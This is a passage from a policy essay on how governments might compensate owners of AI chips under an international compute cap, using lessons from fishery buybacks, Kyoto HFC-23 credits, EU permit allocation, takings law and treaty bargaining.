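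Creep comes from learning as well as from better equipment. In an Australian prawn fishery, trawlers that installed satellite navigation with a plotter fished 7% better in the first year than boats with neither, and 12% better by the third, as crews learned to use it. A ban on new equipment would not have stopped that learning, just as a ban on new chips would not stop better software from running on old ones. Laws against new methods can work, however. Hoyle cites a study that found almost no innovation in the Dutch herring fisheries in more than 300 years, because the law prevented it. The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to do something similar.

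### The Bering Sea pollock buyout

Pollock from the Bering Sea, off Alaska, makes up about a third of the American commercial catch. In the 1990s each part of the fleet had a shared quota, and its season closed when its boats had caught that amount. Owners therefore raced to catch fish before their competitors did, and bought more capacity than the quota required. The fishery had 30 factory trawlers, which catch fish and process them on board. In the American Fisheries Act of 1998, Congress permanently barred nine of them by name, most of them foreign-owned, from fishing there.

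The government paid the owners $90.2 million, or about $10 million a ship, according to GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000). Of this, $15.2 million came from taxpayers and $75 million from a 30-year federal loan to the pollock industry at 7.09% interest. Boats that delivered their catch to plants on or near the shore repaid the loan through a fee of 0.6 cents a pound, about $13 a metric ton. They finished in February 2020, ten years early, after paying $147.3 million in principal and interest (NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program*).

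The owners of these inshore boats had a reason to accept the fee, because the same act raised the inshore share of the main quota from 35% to 50%. The remaining factory trawlers paid nothing toward the loan, although they had nine fewer competitors. Owners of the chips that remain in use under a compute cap could repay a buyout in the same way. If a government bought one chip for every chip that stayed in service, at a book value of $25,000, and recovered the money over four years of constant use, the fee would be about 71 cents per chip-hour before interest. A large enough scarcity rent could cover that. But the pollock fee worked because the inshore fleet kept fishing for 20 years. Under a falling cap, chips charged the fee in the first year might be idle by the third.

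The nine trawlers had caught about 113,000 metric tons of pollock in 1998, or 10% of the fleet's active capacity. Eight were scrapped, and the ninth could never fish in American waters again. New factory trawlers could enter only as replacements, so the fleet did not regain the lost capacity.

The act also let the owners of the remaining ships form a cooperative and divide a guaranteed quota among themselves. Because they no longer had to race each other for fish, they needed fewer ships. GAO's *Fishery Management* (2000) counts 20 eligible factory trawlers after the buyout, of which 16 fished in the first half of 1999 and 14 later that year. Owners thus idled six ships without payment, compared with the nine that the government had bought. They also took more time to process fish and got 20% more product from each pound.

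This part of the program would be hard to copy for AI because officials cannot measure a model's capability as directly as they can weigh fish. Once the total catch is fixed, a better boat only means that the fleet needs fewer boats. A laboratory with a guaranteed share of compute, however, would still gain by finding better algorithms before its rivals, so the race would continue under the cap.

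The quota rules also required an inshore boat to deliver fish at least once a year to keep its share, so owners could not scrap boats they no longer needed. If regulators tied compute allowances to particular machines, owners would likewise keep obsolete chips plugged in.

### Where the capacity came back

Two other American buybacks in the 1990s lacked the pollock program's limits on entry.

| Program | Cost | Bought | Share of catch removed | What followed |
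|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bering Sea pollock | $90.2 million | 9 factory trawlers | 10% | No return, and more ships idled |
| New England groundfish | $24.4 million | 79 boats and their permits | 19% | 62 inactive boats began fishing |
| Washington State salmon | $14.0 million | 827 permits | 24% of the coastal catch, then 14% statewide | 229 sellers fished in Oregon or Alaska |

In 1996, New England had 1,763 permits for groundfish such as cod and haddock, and 691 of them were not used to land any groundfish that year. The government bought only 79 boats and left the unused permits valid. By 1998, 62 previously inactive boats were catching groundfish. They replaced only 10% of the catch that the buyback had removed, but the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) estimated from their size and engine power that they had over two-thirds of the potential capacity of the 79 purchased boats.

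GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 people who had sold boats in the buyback, and 26 of them were still fishing for groundfish. Nine had used the government's money to buy another boat for that fishery. Eight of those boats together caught 1.5 million pounds under their new owners, up from 0.8 million. Nine other sellers had moved mainly to lobster, which was already overfished in much of the region. But the buyback was also meant as relief for people hurt by fishing restrictions, so officials never intended to keep all the sellers out of fishing.

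Washington State bought permits and let the owners keep their boats. Salmon fishing there did not recover during the study, largely because the catch fell by 40% between 1994 and 1998 and prices were weak. Permit sellers who fished in Oregon increased their salmon catch by more than 70%, and those in Alaska more than tripled their catch of other fish. A compute buyout could fail in the same way if a company retired chips in a member state and spent the money on a data center outside the agreement.

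Price also affects which boats leave. An agency that expects only unproductive boats will offer little, and only the owners of unproductive boats will accept. *Fisheries Buybacks* suggests raising the offer, holding several rounds or letting owners bid. Even a well-priced buyback can undo its own effect, because it makes fishing more profitable for the boats that remain. Without secure shares or taxes, according to *Buybacks in Fisheries*, the higher profit encourages the same investment that created too many boats.

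### Buying boats in order to sell them

In New England, the boats came back after the payment. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, warned that owners may respond even earlier, when they expect a buyback. They treat part of a boat's price as refundable, so they invest more. They may also keep old boats and unused permits, hoping to sell them. Economists call this a time-consistency problem because a payment that makes sense once there are too many boats also encourages overinvestment if owners expect it.

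Suppose a fishery will earn $100 million over the lifetime of a generation of boats, shared equally among them, and each boat costs $1 million. If anyone may enter, owners keep buying boats until there are 100, when each one just recovers its cost. If owners also expect a future buyback to be worth an average of $250,000 per boat beyond what the boat would have earned by fishing, each boat needs to earn only $750,000 from fish, so they buy 133. If the government later removes 33, the fleet returns to the 100 boats it would have had without the program, but taxpayers have paid for the excess boats and fish stocks have been under extra pressure in the meantime.

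The example assumes that owners are confident of payment and that entry stays open. A government that restricted entry before anyone expected a buyback would avoid much of the problem. Individual quotas give each owner a tradable share of the catch, but Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that these quotas cannot be relied on to remove the problem fully.

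Chip buyers would have a stronger incentive than boat owners to buy more when compensation is promised, since chips lose value faster. Under the threefold cap, a company with a new fleet loses about 70% of the purchase price on idle chips. If the government promises to refund the book value of every idled chip, that loss disappears. The company could then buy chips it would otherwise have refused, keep whatever they earned before the next cut, and leave the rest of the risk to taxpayers.

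### The factories that made more waste

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let companies in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sell them to buyers in richer countries with emission targets. Each credit represented the equivalent of one ton of carbon dioxide. The scheme, called the Clean Development Mechanism, attracted makers of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for nonstick plastics. Their factories produce a small amount of HFC-23 as waste, and the scheme counted each ton of it as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Burning the gas cost less than €1 per credit.

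A factory that produced 30 kilograms of waste HFC-23 with each ton of the refrigerant HCFC-22 earned 351 credits for destroying the waste, worth about €3,500 at €10 each. Michael Wara of Stanford University calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. A year later, he and David Victor estimated that the credits would cost buyers €4.7 billion up to 2012, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

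The officials who wrote the rules had foreseen part of the problem. Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could earn credits, which removed the reason to build new ones for the money. The rules also capped the HCFC-22 output used to calculate credits at past levels, and the waste rate at 3%. Below those limits, operators could still influence how much waste they made. Lambert Schneider, a climate policy researcher, reported in 2011 that two factories had produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it than when they could. His data also suggested that some factories had set their HCFC-22 output with the credits in mind. Differences in factory maintenance and demand could explain some of the changes, but are unlikely to explain why their timing matched the availability of credits so closely.

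Russia, which took part in a parallel Kyoto scheme, provides stronger evidence. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that after Russian officials dropped the limits on how much waste could earn credits, every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial gas, increased its waste output to record levels.

The board that ran the Clean Development Mechanism suspended new HFC-23 credits in 2010 while it investigated. In 2011 it lowered the amount of HFC-23 that could earn credits to 1% of HCFC-22 production, which cut the credits per ton of HCFC-22 from 351 to 117. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. In 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense. This was cheap for them, but an order to idle chips would cost owners far more. Atmospheric measurements showed record HFC-23 emissions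 in 2018, after China and India had reported almost eliminating theirs, so compliance needs to be verified under both orders and payments.

### Chips bought while a cap is being negotiated

Owners would get no compensation for anything they bought after a cut-off date. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and talks last two years, chips bought during the talks would make up about 85% of what owners had paid for their fleets by signing. Without a cut-off, most of the compensation would go to people who knew a cap was possible. The date should be no later than the day governments announce it, because a future date would start a rush to buy.

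Most of those buyers would have wanted the chips anyway, to serve customers, and they would oppose an agreement that gave them nothing. An agreement with a cut-off date could still let them use their chips under the cap, while paying compensation only for older chips. This would require reliable purchase dates, which sellers' invoices could supply, though companies might backdate sales between their own subsidiaries.

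The HFC-23 factories passed a cut-off test but still raised their earnings, because the scheme paid for a quantity they could influence. If a government based compensation on recent income or hours of use, owners would have a reason to inflate both. It would be safer to pay once for each chip that inspectors had seen destroyed or moved to permitted use, and never more than the owner had paid for it. A flat price of $31,250 per H100-equivalent would repeat the mistake, since newer chips supply the same computing for less, and a company could buy them, hand them in and keep the difference. Yearly payments for keeping chips switched off would be worse, because owners could buy old chips cheaply just to leave them idle.

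Limits on re-entry would have to cover both the sellers and everyone else. An owner paid to retire 10,000 chips would agree not to replace them, at home or through a company abroad. The New England permits show why that would not be enough. If each state received an allowance for more chips than it already had, the unused part would work like a permit for a boat that had not been fishing, and new chips could fill it as soon as the old ones were gone. Negotiators could cancel a matching amount of allowance for every chip they bought. They would also need to decide whether to count chips ordered during the talks but not yet delivered. If those chips counted, companies could place large orders just to claim a bigger allowance.

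## Grandfathering, buyback and cash compensation compared

A cut-off date would stop owners from buying chips just to be paid for them, but governments would still have to decide what to give the owners of older chips. Governments could choose among six schemes or combine several.

| Scheme | Who pays | What officials measure | Total capacity | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas by past holdings | AI customers, through higher rents | Chips held on a past date | Falls with the quotas | The largest holders on that date |
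| Exemption until chips wear out | Customers and chipmakers | Serial numbers and purchase dates | Stays high for years, then drops | Owners of the newest chips |
| Tradable quotas sold at auction | Chip owners | Running chips against permits held | Falls with the permits | Whoever receives the proceeds |
| Government purchase | Taxpayers, or a fee on remaining chips | Chips handed over, and their age | Falls if the seller's quota is canceled | Owners of old chips, and indebted owners |
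| Cash for losses | Taxpayers | Income the owner would have had | Depends on the cap alone | Owners with the most optimistic forecasts |
| Conversion to public use | Lenders and shareholders, if the price is low | Assets sold, and their new use | Unchanged, unless the cap covers them | Researchers and other public users |

### Quotas by past holdings

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a cap on the computing that companies use to run AI models, to save energy and help small companies compete. It describes the simplest way to give out free allowances in emissions trading, multiplying each company's past emissions by a number below one. For compute, a factor of one third would give a company with 300,000 H100-equivalents a quota of 100,000. The five largest owners would receive 71% of the quotas, in line with their share of the world's AI compute.

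The chip count is open to dispute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks delivered chips, including those not yet installed, and does not subtract retired ones. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold but only 16 million were in operation. At the 2025 price of an H100, the 4 million difference would have cost $125 billion. An owner with uninstalled chips would want quotas based on deliveries.

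Officials would also have to decide whether to give quotas to the companies that own chips or to the companies that use them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and both rented nearly all of them. If cloud firms received the quotas, they could raise rents when contracts came up for renewal. If OpenAI and Anthropic received them, the cloud firms could run those chips only with a customer's permission.

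States would argue over the formula too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a blogger's review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, discusses the same problem for the scenario's cap on robots. China leads in robots, so the reviewer expects the United States to reject quotas based on current holdings, while quotas per person would shrink China's lead. For AI chips, the two governments would probably take the opposite positions. China has about four times the population of the United States, so an equal allowance per person would give it about four times the American quota.

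Many emissions schemes avoid rewarding past pollution by using a benchmark to set allowances. Officials multiply a company's current output, such as tons of steel, by an efficient producer's emissions per ton. An AI version might multiply the text a company's models produce by the computing an efficient company would use per unit of text. Because output is not limited, the allowances would grow with AI sales unless officials scaled them all back each year.

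A benchmark would also reward companies for the efficiency gains that make a falling cap necessary. Bornstein and Bedi want policy to encourage such gains, and they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found ways to train and run models with much less computing while American export rules limited its access to chips. Under a safety cap, the same methods would force the parties to lower the cap faster. Any cap that makes compute scarce encourages efficiency to some degree, but a benchmark would strengthen that incentive.

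### Exempting chips until they wear out

Exempting existing chips spares their owners any loss and needs no payment, but it hardly reduces capacity at first. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and each chip lasted five years, about 85% of the exempted capacity would still be running after three years, when a cap falling threefold a year would allow only 4% of the starting level. About 61% would still be running after four years, and the rest would reach the end of its life during the fifth.

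Owners would also have a reason to keep exempted chips running longer than usual, since they could not replace them. Stavins (2006) argued in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that American rules with stricter standards for new plants than for old ones had slowed the replacement of dirty equipment. Some cloud chips have already lasted eight or nine years. An exemption would need an end date for each chip, and negotiators would have to set it before anyone knew how long the chips would last.

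Existing chips would still involve some expense. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would trace them and move them to licensed data centers that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of the chips. If the world stock were 44 million H100-equivalents, 660,000 would be missing. Buying all of those at the price of a new H100 would cost about $21 billion, so a government could afford to pay generously for any that private owners declared. Payment would not recover chips that a government itself had hidden.

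### How a cap can raise owners' income

When a cap makes compute scarce, customers bid up the rent on the chips that remain. Whether owners earn more or less in total depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, cutting supply to 80% multiplies the price by (1/0.8)^(1/elasticity).

Suppose 100 chips rent for $2 an hour each, so their owners take in $200 an hour. A cap then lets only 80 of them run.

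| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $3.13 (up 56%) | $2.24 (up 12%) |
| Owners' income per hour | $250 (up 25%) | $179 (down 11%) |

If customers have few substitutes for AI computing, owners would therefore be better off than before the cap. At a demand elasticity of 1, the higher rent offsets the smaller number of chips.

A deeper cut makes the result depend even more on the elasticity. If the cap allowed only a third of the chips to run, an elasticity of 2 would raise the rent by 73% and reduce owners' income by 42%, much less than the two-thirds of chips left idle. An elasticity of 0.5 would multiply the rent by nine, to $18 an hour, and triple owners' income. That is hard to believe, because at that price many customers would do without AI or hire people instead.

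No one seems to have measured this elasticity well. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. That implies high rents with or without a cap, but we can't tell from it how customers would respond to even higher rents. Demand usually becomes more elastic over time as customers find alternatives, so owners would probably gain most in the first years of a cap.

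The loss estimates for a fleet of 100,000 chips assumed that rents stayed the same. Suppose the cap idles 20,000 of those chips, with a book value of $25,000 each, and the owner claims $500 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, rents would rise enough for the other 80,000 chips to bring in about $440 million a year more than the whole fleet did before, so the owner would recover the $500 million in about 14 months without compensation. Paying for every idle chip without counting the extra rent on the others would compensate companies that had profited from the cap.

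### Free permits in the European Union

European power companies gained in this way when the EU began trading carbon permits in 2005 and governments gave them nearly all of their permits free. A company that burned coal used up permits it could otherwise have sold, so it added their market value to the price of electricity. If a plant emitted a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a permit sold for €20, the company would generate power only when the price covered its fuel plus €20. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60–100% of the permits' value. At that rate, this plant would earn an extra €12–20 per megawatt-hour from its free permits.

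Most power companies in the EU have had to buy their emissions permits since 2013, but much of the EU's heavy industry still gets them free. Bornstein and Bedi list the EU, China, California and South Korea among the places that give permits away, and explain that governments do this to stop factories from moving to countries with looser rules. A compute agreement could rely less on free quotas for this purpose if it kept chips from leaving member states, as the MIRI draft would.

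Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, modeled a carbon market for the United States. They found that giving away fewer than 15% of the permits would generally prevent losses in the industries that would otherwise lose the largest share of their profits. Giving away all of them would overpay those industries, in many cases more than doubling their profits. The loss of output was also about a third smaller when the government sold the permits and used the money to cut income tax rates than when it gave every permit away.

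The 15% figure would not hold for the first years of a falling compute cap. Energy companies could pass most of the cost of permits on to customers, but owners with surplus chips could not. In the example with 100 chips and 80 permits, owners could run an idle chip for little more than the price of electricity, so they would bid for permits until almost all the rent went to the government. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would need to receive about 80% of the permits free to earn as much as before the cap. At an elasticity of 2, they would lose 11% even if they received every permit free.

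This changes as the surplus chips wear out. A company that must buy a new chip to use a permit will subtract the chip's cost from its bid, and customers will start to bear more of the cost. Governments could therefore give away a large share of the permits at first, sell the rest, and reduce the free share to zero over about five years. This schedule would protect past investment without giving owners a permanent claim on the scarcity rent.

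### Selling the permits

The question of who should own the scarcity rent involves far more money in Plan A. In that scenario, the United States has a 2032 cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute (more than 100 times the world's present stock), and a robot permit costs about $200,000. Selling all the robot permits at that price in a single year would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. That is close to the $45,000 dividend the reviewer reports for 2032, although Astral Codex Ten's summary has the dividend starting at $25,000 a year later. If the government gave the permits to today's manufacturers, their shareholders would receive the $16 trillion.

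Those shareholders are a small group. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of American public stocks exceeds 0.9, on a scale where 1 means one person owns everything. They expect compute and robots to become the main limit on growth once AI can do all essential work, so that income increasingly goes to whoever owns them. They consider both state-issued permits for compute and robots and taxes on them, and conclude that policies that spread capital income widely are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Free quotas based on past holdings would instead concentrate that income, and the quotas would become more valuable as AI improved.

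Trading gives an owner some return on idle chips if the government has given it quotas to sell. Companies with newer chips would buy the quotas because they get more work from each permitted operation. Trading doesn't change the total capacity allowed under the cap, but large companies could buy up most of the quotas. Trading between states could also move computing power to a rival, so the United States and China would probably restrict sales to each other.

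### What a buyback would cost

A rough estimate of the chips' remaining value is their number times the price of each times the share of their life that is left. Ten million H100-equivalents at $31,250 each, with half their life left, would be worth about $156 billion. All three inputs need updating.

The stock has grown most, to about 44 million H100-equivalents. Bornstein and Bedi still value one H100 at $30,000, but Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, relays an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023. One year at that rate lowers $31,250 to about $21,000. Half is too low an estimate of the chips' remaining life, because when purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the average chip is about a year old and has 79% of a five-year life left.

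| H100-equivalents | Price each | Life left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $31,250 | 50% | $156 billion |
| 44 million | $31,250 | 50% | $688 billion |
| 44 million | $21,000 | 50% | $462 billion |
| 44 million | $21,000 | 79% | $730 billion |

The assumed life of a chip matters less than the other inputs. Epoch AI puts it at three to six years, and across that range the last figure would vary only from about $650 billion to $760 billion. The estimate covers only chips, and data center buildings and power connections could add a great deal.

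The $730 billion total is large but in proportion to the industry's spending. The five biggest American owners spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). At that rate, they would spend $730 billion in about nine and a half months. If each country paid for the chips on its own territory, the American share would be about $525 billion, or roughly $1,500 per person. Each year of delay would raise the bill by about two-thirds, because the stock of chips grows faster than prices fall.

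If the cap fell to a third of existing capacity, a government would need to buy only the two-thirds that had to stop. This would cost about $440 billion if owners handed over their oldest chips.

These figures assume that owners have to sell at book value. At a rent of $2 an hour, a chip in constant use earns about $17,000 a year after electricity, more than the $16,600 that the last row implies for each H100-equivalent. An owner who could legally keep the chip running would refuse to sell at that price. A voluntary buyback before a cap would therefore attract mostly old or unused chips, as Germany's auctions attracted unprofitable coal plants. After a cap, chips without quotas would be cheap, but the government would still have to outbid other companies for any chip that came with a quota.

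Unlike the American buyer of Russian uranium, a government that bought back chips could not recover its money by reselling them. A promise of future purchases would also encourage overinvestment, as with fishing boats. A buyback works best as a single offer for chips bought before the cut-off date.

### Cash for lost profits

An owner could also keep its chips and receive money for its losses from the cap. Officials would then have to estimate what the owner would have earned without the cap, and for AI companies that estimate depends on how fast one expects AI to transform the economy.

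*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, the blogger who reviewed Plan A, models a two-year pause in AI development that starts in 2028 and slows progress fivefold. He wanted to judge the risk to his own AI shares and the likely political opposition.

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
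| Five largest cloud and internet firms | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |

The three groups would lose about $14 trillion at first. The five largest owners' share of the chips in the buyback estimate is worth about $520 billion, or 7% of their $7.5 trillion loss in the model. The rest of that loss is mostly expected growth. Without a pause, AI revenue in the model rises from $930 billion in 2027 to $200 trillion in 2040, though Bayesian Investor calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary". The length of the pause hardly matters in the model. The five firms lose 34% with a one-year pause and 37% with a four-year one, because he expects regulation to keep slowing progress after the pause ends.

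No government would pay $14 trillion, and it would be wrong to try, since share prices can swing by trillions with investors' mood. In the model, the five firms regain more than $2 trillion within a year. The unrecovered cost of chips already bought is a much safer basis for payment. Invoices show the purchase price, and officials could subtract what the chips had earned and any extra rent on chips that still ran. Chipmakers would still receive nothing, though in the model they lose a larger share of their value than the cloud firms do.

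### A public cloud from stranded data centers

Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed in March that governments buy stranded data centers and run them as a public cloud alongside private providers. The plan was meant for a collapse in AI investment, when specialist cloud firms and companies set up to own single data centers might go bankrupt and sell buildings, chips and sometimes power plants at steep discounts, even in court-ordered auctions.

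Congress could authorize the national laboratories and state computing centers to bid. The sites could join the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to public and commercial computing. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push prices up, because he wants the public to gain from the crash without rescuing the companies. Lenders and shareholders would bear the loss, so his plan offers almost no compensation.

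The plan would fit a limit on the size of training runs fairly well. Companies would have more training chips than they could use, some sites would fail, and the government could use the failed sites for scientific work the agreement allowed. The added computing would lower computing rents, helping customers and hurting the remaining owners.

Under a limit on total capacity, chips without quotas would be cheap because no one could run them, and the government would have to set aside quotas for its own cloud. At a rent of $3.13 an hour, quotas for a million chips would be worth about $27 billion a year to private companies. The public would bear this cost because the government would give up quotas it could have sold. A government that drove down the price of chips by its own order and then bought them at the lower price would also look bad and might lose in court.

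Ramzanali mentions a gentler alternative, in which companies lease spare computing to public systems. They would still own the chips and could use them again if the agreement ended. Leasing suits a temporary cap better than a sale does, but it would let companies return quickly to large training runs.

### Whether to pay at all

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, made the best-known case against payment in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that investors should treat a change in the law like a change in the market. No one compensates a company when a rival invents a better chip, and the risk of loss makes companies invest carefully. Cash, exemptions and delays all weaken that incentive, so his objection also applies to grandfathering. Investors can protect themselves by spreading their money across many companies or buying insurance.

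Suppose a company can buy chips for $100 million. The chips will earn $150 million if there is no cap and $30 million if there is one, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average is $90 million, so the company should not buy. If the government promises to make up any shortfall below the purchase price, the company receives $150 million or $100 million, an average of $125 million, and buys. On average, taxpayers pay $35 million and the country as a whole is $10 million worse off than if no one had bought the chips.

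Kaplow's argument applies well to the shareholders of Microsoft or Google, many of whom own the whole market through index funds. It applies less well to a town that depends on one data center, or to a worker trained to maintain it, since neither can spread the risk. But the schemes in the table pay chip owners, and would pay the town or the worker only if governments added a separate fund.

The cut-off date partly resolves Kaplow's objection, because paying for chips that owners have already bought cannot make them buy more of those chips. But investors in the next risky technology will have seen the payment and may expect one too. A government could limit this problem by refunding less than the full cost, so that owners still bear part of the risk.

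Supporters of payment first argue from fairness. The Supreme Court said in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the Takings Clause keeps the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. A compute cap would protect everyone, but only a few companies would lose the use of their machines. Opponents can reply that these companies created the danger and expected to profit from it, and that a factory owner has no right to payment when the government bans a poisonous discharge. This reply is stronger against a laboratory that trained frontier models than against a cloud firm that rented chips to hospitals.

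Reliance is a separate argument for compensation, because the government may have encouraged the investment it later restricts. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists ways in which Washington has supported the industry, including direct investment in AI companies, tax breaks for data centers, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, presents this support as a bailout that has already begun and wants the government to rule out more. But an owner could cite the same list as proof that officials had encouraged it to build. A fair settlement would count that encouragement in the owner's favor and subtract the subsidies from the compensation.

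AI Now's case concerns companies that would fail because they had invested too much, and the government does not owe investors protection from that. A cap differs because the government causes the loss. In practice, officials would struggle to separate the two kinds of loss. Ramzanali reports that J.P. Morgan analysts added up what private markets could lend or invest and found that $1.4 trillion of planned AI construction might still need "Alternative Capital/Government". A company facing bankruptcy could welcome a cap that came with compensation. Valuing chips on a date before talks began would not solve this, since that date could fall at the height of a boom, when investors' optimism had inflated prices. Officials could instead pay the lower of book value and market value just before the cap took effect, with the market value adjusted to remove the fall in price that the cap had caused.

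Frank Michelman's *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) proposed comparing the cost of settling claims with "demoralization costs", the harm done when uncompensated losers, and others who fear the same treatment, lose confidence and invest less. Settling with a few large chip owners would cost less than settling thousands of small claims, which favors payment under this test. But some fear of investing in frontier AI would help the cap succeed. The harm would come if the fear spread to power plants, factories or other assets that governments want companies to build.

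The remaining argument for compensation is practical. Michael Trebilcock argued in *Dealing with Losers* (2014) that governments often fail to make worthwhile reforms because they ignore the people who will lose by them. If a cap prevents a disaster, paying $440 billion to get it adopted could be worthwhile even if the owners deserve nothing. Payment could also lose votes. Understanding AI notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with many candidates running against data centers. Their voters are unlikely to welcome payments to Amazon and Google. Free quotas would be easier to pass because the cost would appear in customers' bills instead of the federal budget, although they could give the owners more than cash compensation would.

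## Whether the largest holders become the main veto players

Governments have to agree to a cap before anyone can argue over compensating chip owners, which voters might resent. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so it would lose the most from a falling cap, and no useful agreement could take effect without it. If it refused to join, that loss would not necessarily be the reason.

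In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or group whose consent is needed to change a policy. Constitutions create some veto players, such as presidents and legislative chambers, and party politics creates others, such as partners in a coalition government. Adding a veto player makes change harder only if the new one objects to something the others would accept.

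A large loss does not give a company or country a veto. Nvidia could lose most of its future orders, but it has no vote on a treaty. China could block an agreement, even one that left all its chips running.

| Actor | Loss under a falling cap | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Lower share prices, a smaller lead over China | Can refuse to negotiate, sign or ratify |
| US Senate | Jobs and investment in members' states | 34 of 100 senators can defeat a treaty |
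| China's leadership | Few chips now, but its plans to add more | Can refuse to sign |
| Five largest American owners | Use of many of their chips (71% of world compute) | None formally |
| Nvidia and TSMC | Most future orders for AI chips | None formally |
| Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | Exports of chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Can refuse to monitor their factories |

Companies can still influence the officials who do have a veto. Whether those officials want to use it depends on what they expect to gain and lose.

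### When joining is worthwhile

A state will join if its benefit from the agreement, after any side payment, is at least as large as its loss. Suppose state A, the larger holder, gains 40 from a lower risk of an AI disaster but loses 60 through idle chips and a smaller lead. State B gains 30 and loses 5. Without a payment, A is 20 worse off and refuses, while B is 25 better off. If B pays A between 20 and 25, neither is worse off and both join.

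The two states together gain only 5, so a small mistake can ruin the deal. If A's real loss is 66, it needs 26, which is more than B will pay. A has a reason to exaggerate its loss and B has a reason to play down its benefit, and either bluff could end the talks. The deal depends just as much on how seriously A takes the danger. If A values the lower risk at less than 35, no payment that B would accept can bring it in.

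In practice, compensation would mean China paying the United States, which neither government could easily defend at home. China could offer something other than cash, such as trade concessions or a cap that lets the United States keep more of its chips. In 1921, U.S. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap the largest naval building program without asking for money, though he did get parity with Britain and a limit on Japan.

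Compensating companies at home shifts their loss to taxpayers without reducing the country's total loss. Suppose A gains 40 from the agreement but loses 60, of which 45 falls on chip owners and 15 on the state, which loses part of its military and economic lead. If taxpayers refund the 45, the companies have no reason to object, but the country is still 20 worse off. The payment therefore helps only if the government was already willing to sign and the companies stood in its way. The government might be willing if officials counted only the benefit of 40 and the lost lead of 15. They would then see a net gain of 25 and could refund up to 25 of the companies' 45 loss, or about 56%, before the agreement stopped looking worthwhile.

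If the state's own loss is 45 and the companies' is 15, the government is 5 worse off before it pays anyone. A domestic buyout can't fix this, because the government objects to losing its lead, which the companies can't sell back to it. Only B can help, by paying A or by accepting terms that leave A with more of its lead.

### What a small asset loss does to a fragile deal

In Gan's model of a pause, a country joins only if cooperation, minus the cost of monitoring, is worth more to it than an open race. In the worked example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and racing 1.0, so neither would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each of them about 0.86 at the start, so the agreement is worthwhile. Two years later it costs 1.80, because compute has grown and a cheater could catch up faster, so both refuse. Gan chose these values to illustrate the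 model and has no evidence for them.

Nobody loses chips in Gan's agreement, since compute keeps growing during the pause. Adding a loss makes the agreement much more fragile. Suppose the leader would lose 0.3 by idling chips and could avoid that loss by cheating. Its gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and cheating becomes more tempting. The monitoring needed to deter it now costs 1.36, which is more than the remaining gain, so a loss of only a fifth of the original gain is enough to make the leader refuse.

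A payment of 0.3 from the follower can save the deal if the follower deposits the money at the start and the leader receives it only by complying. If the leader received the money whether or not it complied, it would be as tempted to cheat as before. Both countries would have to pay for the heavier monitoring, and the follower would then do better by racing. The American buyer of Russian uranium avoided a similar problem by paying only after delivery.

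### Oil exporters and the owners of threatened assets

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) gives the best theoretical reason to expect compute holders to block a cap. It describes climate politics as a fight between owners of two kinds of assets: those that lose value when governments limit emissions, such as oil fields and coal plants, and those that climate change damages if governments don't, such as coastal homes and fisheries. An owner's position depends on which kind it holds more of, and owners fight hardest when they could lose nearly everything.

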